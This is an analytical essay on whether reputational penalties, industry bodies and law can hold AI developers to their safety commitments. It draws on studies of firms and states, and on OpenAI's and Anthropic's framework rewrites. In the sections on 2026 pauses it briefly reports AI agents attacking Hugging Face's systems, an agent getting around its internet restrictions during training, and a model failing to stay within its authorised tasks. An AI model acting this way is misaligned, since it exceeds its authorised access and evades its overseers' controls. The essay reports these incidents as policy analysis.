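British financial regulators used to say nothing about a case until they had finished it and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct, the fine and any compensation at once, which makes the reputational loss much easier to isolate. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) starts with 341 announcements from 2001 to early 2011 and keeps 40. It drops those about individuals or unlisted companies, those where the news had leaked, and those where something else could have moved the share price.

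In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage policies or by telling shareholders bad news late. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, who didn't trade with it. Some of these companies had failed to check for money laundering, and others had traded shares to move the market price.

| Average, as a share of market value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
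|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detectable |

The difference makes sense if people use a company's past conduct to predict how it will treat them. Savers who hear that a bank sold worthless policies have good reason to fear being sold one too. If they hear that the bank handled a criminal's money, they may disapprove, but their own savings are no less safe.

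Armour and colleagues describe reputational losses as nearly nine times the size of fines. Across all 40 cases, the average reputational loss was 1.41 per cent of market value and the average fine was 0.15 per cent, which gives about that ratio. But the loss was only about five times as large as fines and compensation together, and money paid in compensation costs a company just as much as money paid in fines.

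The sample is small, and the size of the effect depends on which cases it includes. Armour and colleagues had dropped 43 listed-company cases. When they put 40 of them back, for a total of 80, the average fall for harm to customers and investors halved to 1.32 per cent and was statistically significant on only one of their two tests. Harm to third parties still produced no fall. Armour and colleagues also cite a study of a much wider range of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier research had, perhaps because it included less serious cases.

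Damaged trust seems to explain the fall in the companies' shares better than having to give up a profitable practice does. Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, with misconduct that didn't, such as poor protection of customers' data. The shares lost no more value after the profitable kind.

### Pollution

Pollution mostly harms people who live near a factory, and few of them buy anything from it. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares lost an amount of value similar to their legal penalties. The fall was larger for companies that faced larger penalties. Investors therefore seem to have expected these companies to pay penalties but not to lose customers.

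According to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the study, the sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with known penalties for 148. In those cases, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26 per cent of a company's market value, while its shares fell by an average of only 0.62 per cent. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the fall seemed to come from lost reputation, but that share was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

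*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the original data and then with more recent cases. It confirmed the earlier result and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, even though the original violations all took place before social media and before many investors had environmental policies.

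Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides their victims. For example, a company that falsifies its accounts is often already in trouble, so its collapse doesn't show how customers or investors would treat a healthy company that behaved badly. The British study is more convincing on this point because the same regulators punished both kinds of misconduct and the researchers measured both in the same way. But it has only 14 third-party cases, too few to rule out a modest loss.

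### Which AI safety failures would cost a developer its customers

AI developers' safety commitments cover some failures that would hurt paying customers and many that would hurt other people:

| Failure | Who suffers most | Reason for customers to leave |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a client's files | The client | Strong |
| A model reveals documents that a business gave it in confidence | The business | Strong |
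| A chatbot encourages a distressed user to harm himself | The user | Strong for families and schools, weaker for companies |
| A developer exaggerates its safety testing to people buying its shares | Investors | Moderate |
| An agent breaks into another company's computers | That company | Moderate, if customers fear being next |
| A thief steals model weights and uses them for cyberattacks | The public | Weak |
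| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The public | Weak |
| A developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong | Nobody yet | Weak |

Most of the severe risks that the Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum focus on are near the bottom of the table. A law firm that uses a model to summarise contracts gets the same summaries whether or not the developer tested the model for its knowledge of viruses. The firm might even prefer a developer that skipped the test if that developer's model came out two months sooner.

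In the first invented example of the deterrence formula, the threat of exclusion offset only $100 million of the developer's $2 billion gain, and the chance of detection was one half. At that chance of detection, a reputational loss of $3.8 billion would offset the remaining $1.9 billion. For a developer worth $1 trillion, a $3.8 billion loss is 0.38 per cent of its value, far below the 2.31 per cent that British companies lost for harming customers or investors.

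If that figure carried over to AI, ordinary concern for reputation would protect customers without an industry body. It might not carry over fully, because the average company in the British sample was worth about £24 billion, and larger companies lost a smaller proportion of their value. For commitments that protect outsiders, the best estimate of the reputational loss is about zero, so the developer in the example would still break its promise.

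Customers may care more about harm to outsiders in AI than they do in banking. A bank that learns that a developer's agents have broken into another organization's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, may well worry about what they would do inside its own. Carelessness about one danger could also be a sign of carelessness in general. The developer's staff and investors may also care, since some of them joined or invested because of its stated concern for safety.

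An industry body can also give customers a reason to act on harm that doesn't affect them, as happened when food companies dropped IOI over cleared forests. Without such a body, punishment for this kind of harm has to come mostly from the law. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers, because the market already punishes firms that harm their customers. By the same reasoning, fines for AI developers should be largest when the victims aren't their customers.

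### Why a government might keep its word

Governments often honour treaties even though they have no share price that could fall and no court can force most of them to comply. In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman gives three reasons for this, assuming that states care only about their own interests. If one state breaks an agreement, the others may stop keeping their side of it (reciprocity), punish the offender at some sacrifice to themselves (retaliation), or trust it less in future (reputation).

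A state with a bad reputation gets worse terms from other states. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement is worth $100 million to a state if its partner complies and costs it $50 million if the partner cheats. If the partner is 90 per cent likely to comply, the agreement's expected value is 0.9 × $100 million − 0.1 × $50 million, or $85 million. If the partner is 60 per cent likely to comply, the expected value is $40 million. The less reliable partner can therefore ask for much less in return, or may have to accept inspections that nobody would demand of a state with a good record.

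How far a breach damages a state's reputation depends on what it suggests about the state's future conduct. If a government breaks a promise during a war or a financial crisis, others may still expect it to comply in normal times, whereas a breach for a trivial gain suggests that it will cheat whenever it likes. In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Law* (2002), Guzman argued that law has the most influence where the stakes are modest and the least in matters such as war and arms control, where a state may gain more from one breach than it loses in reputation. If governments come to see AI as decisive for their security, concern for reputation may therefore do little to make them keep their commitments on it.

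### Whether a state has one reputation or several

George Downs and Michael Jones argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that a state has several reputations, for different subjects and sometimes for different partners. A state that neglects its environmental treaties may still be a reliable ally, because its reasons for polluting have little to do with any reasons it might have to abandon an ally. Many scholars had written as if a state had a single reputation, so that breaching any agreement would damage its credibility in all of them.

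A state can damage its reputation in one area without damaging it in others. The United States, for example, fell far behind on its dues to the United Nations in the 1990s, but investors didn't conclude that it would stop paying interest on its bonds. They could see that Congress objected to the UN, not to paying debts in general. Guzman accepts that reputations are partly separate in this way, but thinks others can still learn something from a state's conduct in one area about its conduct elsewhere.

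The disagreement is about what observers learn from a breach. If a government breaks a treaty because its civil service is too weak to carry it out, observers have reason to doubt that it will keep any other treaty that needs a capable civil service. A breach caused by one industry's lobbying casts doubt on fewer treaties. Downs and Jones's argument also fits the evidence on firms, since the British banks that failed to stop money laundering seem to have kept their reputation with savers.

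An AI developer might have one reputation among its customers, for reliable products, and another among safety researchers, for keeping its promises. Being expelled from an industry body for skipping a test would mainly damage the developer's reputation among the researchers, who buy little from it.

### What lenders remember

Government borrowing offers some of the best evidence that reputation can lead a state to keep its promises. Michael Tomz studied about three centuries of this borrowing in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). Foreign lenders can't easily seize a country's property, so it isn't obvious why governments repay them.

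Tomz argues that lenders sort governments into three types. Stalwarts pay even in hard times, fair-weather borrowers pay only when it is easy, and lemons often default even when they could afford to pay. Lenders know little about a new borrower, so they charge it a high interest rate to cover the risk that it is a lemon. As it keeps paying, they come to trust it more and lower the rate. A government that defaults can usually borrow again, but only after it settles with its creditors.

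Lenders also consider the circumstances. They learn little from a default during a worldwide depression, because even decent borrowers are defaulting, but a government that pays when they expect it to default can greatly improve its standing. Argentina's national government kept paying its foreign bonds in the 1930s, when most of Latin America had stopped. Some historians think it paid because it feared losing its trade with Britain. Tomz examines this and other explanations based on threats, including the threat of gunboats, and finds that reputation fits the record better.

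Reputation works well here partly because lenders risk their own money and missed payments are easy to detect. Each lender has a selfish reason to study a government's record and charge more interest if it looks bad, so nobody has to organise a punishment. But Tomz describes a reputation for repaying debts, and a government that always repays its bondholders may still jail its critics, so his evidence doesn't contradict Downs and Jones.

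### Shaming, listing and suspending governments

Emilie Hafner-Burton's 2008 article *Sticks and Stones* tested whether publicity alone improves governments' conduct. She examined what happened in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000 after the United Nations, Amnesty International or the Western news media publicly criticised their governments for human rights abuses. Governments often improved political rights afterwards, for example by holding elections, but they rarely reduced killings and torture, and some became more violent.

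Hafner-Burton gives two explanations for why a government criticised for abuses might reform its elections but still use violence. It may be able to change its election law but unable to control its police. Or it may hold an election to satisfy its critics and use violence to make sure it wins. AI developers could respond to criticism similarly, by publishing a better safety framework, which is easy and visible, without changing a release schedule that outsiders can't see. Critics tend to choose the worst offenders, so it is hard to know how those governments would have behaved without criticism, though Hafner-Burton tried to account for this.

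The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has had more success, although its recommendations aren't legally binding. Since 2010 it has regularly published lists of countries with serious weaknesses, known informally as the grey list and the black list. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Julia Morse, 2019) found that being listed made governments more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in the way the Task Force recommends.

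Morse attributes much of this to banks. A foreign bank that deals with a listed country has to make extra checks and faces a greater risk of punishment by its own regulator, so it may charge more or stop lending there. Businesses in the listed country then have a reason to press their government for reform. For this to happen, the Task Force only has to publish an assessment that banks believe. As with human rights, though, a new law is easier to observe than a change in practice, and a country may pass one mainly to get off the list.

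International organisations can also suspend members. *Credible Commitments?*, a 2019 article by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, examines when they suspend governments that have abused human rights or undermined democracy. Many organisations had promised to punish such conduct but often failed to. Governments with geopolitical weight, such as those with large energy resources, were less likely to be suspended. If AI industry bodies behave in the same way, they will find it easiest to suspend the least influential developers.

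The Task Force's treatment of Russia shows the difference between losing membership and losing access to money. In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Task Force suspended Russia's membership. Russia could no longer attend meetings or help write standards, much as an expelled developer would lose its say in the Frontier Model Forum. But the Task Force didn't put Russia on either list at the time, although Ukraine had asked it to. The suspension alone gave foreign banks no new instruction to treat Russian business as risky, though many were already avoiding it because of Western sanctions.

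### How firms and states differ

Some of the differences make firms easier to influence than states, but others don't:

| | Firms | States |
|---|---|---|
| Who punishes | Customers, investors, lenders, courts and regulators | Other governments, international organisations and lenders |
| Ease of exit | Easy, unless the law or a major customer requires membership | Possible for most organisations, but a state can't leave its neighbours |
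| Survival after disgrace | May go bankrupt or sell the business | Almost certain |
| Change of leadership | A board can replace a chief executive within days | Usually has to wait for an election or an upheaval |
| Domestic audience | Employees and shareholders | Voters, or whoever keeps the government in power |
| Power to make law | Can only lobby for it | Can change its own law |

Customers usually punish a firm by acting in their own interest. A government that wants to punish another has to accept lost trade or worse relations, so it may leave it to other governments. This is one reason powerful states so often go unpunished.

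Firms and states can leave an organisation that penalises them. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly suspended Russia's voting rights in 2014, after the annexation of Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and the assembly restored its rights two years later. In March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave notice that it was leaving, and the Council expelled it the next day. An AI body that depends on a few large developers for its fees could face the same pressure to take an offender back.

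A firm that loses its reputation may fail before it can rebuild it, as DigiNotar did. That prospect should frighten managers, but it can also lead them to hide a problem for as long as they can. A state will still need to borrow and trade in fifty years, so in principle it has more reason than a firm to protect its reputation. But the politicians making its decisions may expect to be in office for only two more years, and their successors will bear much of the damage.

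A new leader can sometimes repair a damaged reputation quickly. In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith argue that other states can punish a particular leader and resume cooperation once that leader is gone, which gives voters a reason to remove him. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras after a coup in 2009 and readmitted it in 2011, under an elected president who had let the deposed one return. Firms can replace their leaders faster. The owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant brought in new nuclear managers before it asked to restart the plant. But a new chief executive with the same investors and competitors may soon face the same temptations.

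Voters may punish a leader who breaks an international promise, but a government can also become more popular by presenting foreign criticism as an insult to the nation. A company is less able to do this, although staff sometimes become more supportive of an employer that they think outsiders have treated unfairly.

The largest difference between firms and states is probably that states can make law. A government that no longer wants to keep a commitment can repeal the domestic law that implements it, and its courts will generally accept the repeal. A firm can rewrite a voluntary promise but can't abolish the laws on fraud or negligence. But a state can also bind itself more firmly than a firm can, by writing the commitment into a statute that later governments would have to repeal in public.

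### Whether firms are more responsive than states

The American companies in the fraud study lost a quarter of their value, on average, on the day the first bad news came out. Governments face no comparable punishment when they break a treaty, and many governments have survived decades of condemnation. A company that loses its customers also has no army or taxes to fall back on.

The studies of share prices measure how much the market punished a firm, but don't record whether the firm behaved better afterwards. Hafner-Burton and Morse examined what governments changed, so a direct comparison of their results with the share-price figures wouldn't show whether firms or states respond more. Where researchers have measured firms' conduct directly, as with the chemical companies in Responsible Care, members didn't cut pollution faster than non-members, despite concern for the industry's reputation.

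The threat of losing reputation may have its greatest effect on firms and governments that never misbehave, which neither kind of study covers. A bank that trains its sales staff properly because it fears a scandal doesn't appear among the 40 British cases, and a government that tightens its banking laws to stay off the grey list doesn't appear among the listed countries. Comparing only those that were caught probably understates how much reputation influences firms and governments.

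The claim that firms respond more than states to a loss of reputation is most plausible when the victims of a firm's misconduct are its customers or investors, who can take their business elsewhere. When the victims are outsiders, the firm's reputational loss is small or undetectable, and the claim has little support. A company that pollutes may therefore lose less from a bad reputation than a government that banks consider a poor credit risk.

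States respond best to punishments that reach them through banks and markets. A lender that raises its interest rate after a state defaults is trying to avoid a loss, as is a customer who leaves a dishonest bank. The grey list works similarly, except that money laundering mostly harms people other than the lender. Regulators have given banks a reason to guard against it by threatening to punish those that are careless.

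That last arrangement is the most useful one for AI. A business customer has little reason of its own to care whether a developer tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but it would have a reason if its insurer charged more for using models from developers that had failed an inspection, or if its regulator required extra checks on those models. A developer could then lose business because of an industry body's published finding, even if the body never voted to expel it, provided that insurers and regulators trusted the finding and were willing to apply it to the largest developers.

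## How AI developers have rewritten or kept commitments under competitive pressure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safety tests every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. The next version of the policy allowed six months between tests. Anthropic (2026) records the lapse in its public history of the policy and says the longer interval will prevent rushed, lower-quality testing.

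The explanation is plausible, and the delay did no apparent harm. But a company that writes its own safety framework can likewise rewrite any rule it finds too strict. Conduct that would have broken the original rule then complies, so an industry body has no violation to punish.

### Changing a rule just before it applies

In May 2025 Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 included protecting the model's weights from theft by anyone except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exempt all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone.

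Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of its policy, thinks the company could not have stopped such an employee in the time it had. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) adds that staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. But Anthropic settled the disagreement in its own favour in the month it had to meet the standard.

Other developers have kept their wording and disputed what it meant. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog, has tracked:

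- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity risk. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods.
- In the same month Google released a much more capable version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. Asked about new risk evaluations, it pointed to those of an earlier model, and later said it had done additional tests.
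- xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said the limit didn't apply to coding models.

xAI's case looks most like a plain breach because the promise contained a number. The other two depend on interpretation, and no independent body had the authority to decide them before the models came out. A company that changes its text openly avoids even this kind of argument.

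### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

In December 2023, OpenAI published *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version of the framework, which it described as a living document. Under this version, OpenAI would release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision for competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI said it would first have to do four things:

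1. confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning seems to be that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help from another. This makes some sense for a recipe that a rival's chatbot already gives to anyone who asks, but less if the two models have different weaknesses or OpenAI's has many more users.

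Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the new provision and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

Outsiders can easily check only the second condition, the public acknowledgement. The fourth could still allow a large reduction in safeguards. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless rival's stopped 60 per cent, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition should prevent this, but OpenAI would assess the risk itself.

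### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The pause is now mostly in the second category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

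Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the speed of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained that risk, it will delay as needed to match them.

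| Company | Earlier promise | Rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release a model only if its remaining risk is "medium" or lower | Require strong safeguards for dangerous models, but possibly relax them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | Don't train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | Delay if clearly ahead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards |

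One careless competitor can weaken both OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises. OpenAI could cite that competitor's release to justify lowering its own requirements, and Anthropic would have to wait only if it were clearly ahead.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And it would eventually need some safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

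Anthropic was blunter about competition elsewhere. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reports. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

The new version added some promises that are easier to check. Anthropic has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set public safety goals and grade its progress towards them, and in some cases submit its risk reports to outside reviewers. An industry body could check whether a report was late, as the UN Global Compact does with its members' reports.

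An industry body could also have a role under the rewritten policy. Anthropic will match its competitors' caution only if it has strong evidence of that caution, and competitors rarely let one another inspect their safeguards. If an industry body's inspectors could confirm that every leading developer had contained the risk, Anthropic would have that evidence and its promise to delay would apply. The policy suggests that standards organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments until governments do.

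### The pressure to call a model safe

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's old policy pushed the company to make its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. That goal was ambitious but achievable. The policy's next levels seemed to require protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years.

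Anthropic's own staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. If they said yes, the company might have to stop while its competitors continued. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was under that pressure himself and may not be the best judge.

Expelling members of an industry body for failing to pause at a danger threshold would give developers another reason to find that their models were below it. Any scheme that relies on exclusion has this problem. Unless outsiders ran the tests, a harsher penalty could make developers less honest about the results.

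Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would lead others to follow. He says some developers not far behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity. He thinks no frontier developer will slow down significantly because of a voluntary policy, and that admitting this therefore does little harm. That prediction may be right, but companies that read it may also feel less embarrassed about not slowing down.

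### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. A third pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing.

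Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large changes. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), which predates the dispute, similarly compares such commitments to a "minimum viable product", an early version that a company releases to learn from its faults. He also said that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding.

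The policy's text supports Karnofsky, since Anthropic had reserved the right to revise it. But the critics have the stronger case on how far people could rely on the promise. Someone who had heard employees call the policy binding would not have expected the company to remove its central condition before that condition had ever forced a long pause.

The original escape clause also had a condition. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, suggested that a company might continue if competitors were racing ahead, but that it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. By rewriting the policy early, Anthropic removed the pledge without having to make this announcement. Karnofsky thinks the announcement would have alarmed nobody, because the evidence of danger would still have been unclear. The new policy keeps part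 of the original idea by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge in its risk reports when a model poses significant risks.

Mowshowitz, one of the critics, still argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially giving up the commitments had more integrity than silently breaking them later or changing the policy just before a release. Others said they had never believed the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, called it empty in a comment quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

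OpenAI and Anthropic both still belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026, a year after OpenAI's change and two months after Anthropic's. Other members may have complained in private, which a membership list wouldn't show.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Later in 2026, both companies held back work, which probably cost them a good deal. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November their leaders each cited these decisions when calling for tighter rules. But few of the decisions were clear cases of a company keeping an earlier promise.

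The best candidate for a kept commitment came in August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework, for cyberattacks. According to a Reuters report that month, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. Its 2025 framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development, so the company seems to have done roughly what it had promised.

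OpenAI's other pauses followed accidents. On 18 August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

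Amodei said Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model followed no particular incident and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and began requiring specially restricted computers for its most sensitive models (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

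Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

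| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Earlier promise to do it | Evidence beyond the company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts internal work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | Largely | None apparent |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | None apparent | Outsiders confirmed the attack, but not the pause |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models | Agent evaded internet restrictions | None apparent | None apparent |
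| OpenAI shelves release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Unclear | Newspaper report |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | None apparent | Similar statement in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in research | No incident | None, but now a promise itself | None yet |

The prospectus is the strongest support for Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that the company told prospective investors on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there could have serious legal consequences, so even this critic believes Anthropic changed its schedule in some way. But nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. METR's staff inside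 the company might be able to confirm the dates and check whether teams respect the 14-day wait.

In February, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause. An April revision of the rewritten policy stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but nothing in the policy clearly required the six-week delay it chose in November. That choice counts against the view that companies hold back only when a commitment forces them to. Without a promise, however, nobody could have held Anthropic to the delay if its managers had decided against it.

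### A limit that the Defense Department wanted removed

A government can threaten to exclude a company for keeping a safety limit. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic kept the restrictions and went to court.

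Anthropic kept its restrictions on military use in the same week that it published version 3.0 and dropped its pledge to pause. Those restrictions were much clearer than the danger thresholds, and the department would have noticed at once if Anthropic had removed them. Keeping them also left Anthropic free to train its next model. The dispute put part of its revenue at risk, whereas a long pause might have made it lose its place among the leading developers. The case suggests that a developer can withstand pressure from a very powerful customer, but it is weak evidence of whether the same developer would stop work while its rivals continued.

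### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect among customers and the media, and thinks it is stronger when the careful company is also the leading one.

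A developer that drops a popular safety practice may lose talented engineers to a competitor that keeps it, even if no industry body or other organisation finds it in breach. A handful of researchers can be extremely valuable to a frontier developer, so losing them could harm it more than leaving the Frontier Model Forum would.

Some evidence supports the argument. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own in September 2023. But governments were asking developers for safety policies at the same time, and those requests may have had more influence than Anthropic's example. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, although OpenAI's first programme gave evaluators less access than Anthropic gave METR.

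Mowshowitz worries that job candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead competitors about how much recruits care about it. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the race because it has to stay near the front to set an example. He argues that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. A company can publicize a new framework or a team of evaluators, but few job candidates would hear about it skipping a test. Competition can spread weaker promises too. Karnofsky hopes other companies will copy version 3.0, including the admission that they won't pause alone.

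### Investors and the share price

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, they rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45. This rise is not enough to conclude that investors reward restraint, or even that they don't punish it.

One day's rise is poor evidence for this. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, built faster with Claude's help, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, as Mynavi News reported. Some investors may have bought Anthropic shares because its products looked more powerful. Those who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay.

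Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to its competitors and reduce its revenue. Shareholders who bought after reading this can't easily complain about a six-week delay. They might be less patient with a year's delay, especially if a competitor used the time to take Anthropic's customers.

### What American law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A voluntary promise becomes a legal duty for as long as it remains in the framework. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons.

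SB 53 also lets the developer choose which promises to include in its compliance framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had complied with SB 53 even if the company had rewritten or broken its more detailed promises.

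The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the hypothetical example where a developer gains $2 billion by breaking a commitment, it would take 2,000 violations for the fines to equal the gain. A finding by the state might still embarrass the developer or help someone else sue.

Laws on deception can apply to promises made outside the official framework. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, as California alleges OpenAI did. Securities law prohibits materially false statements to investors, and Anthropic's listing exposes it to lawsuits from many new shareholders. If Anthropic told the market that it was observing the 14-day wait while its teams ignored the rule, it would face considerable legal risk.

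These laws mostly punish a company for being dishonest about its conduct. A developer that announces it will no longer pause has not deceived anyone about its plans. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements, such as a promise to take safety seriously, because reasonable investors don't rely on them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to make fewer precise promises. That would reduce the developer's legal risk but make its promises less useful to an industry body trying to identify a breach.

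### Rivals, revenue and Washington

A developer that holds back faces competition from its rivals' releases. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic was delaying its next model during part of this period.

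Anthropic kept selling new products. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The delay affected a future model, and Anthropic also held back some general releases until it could detect misuse better. Customers could still buy its recently finished models, so it may have lost little revenue immediately.

Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That is his own estimate, and Anthropic had an interest in showing how much it had sacrificed.

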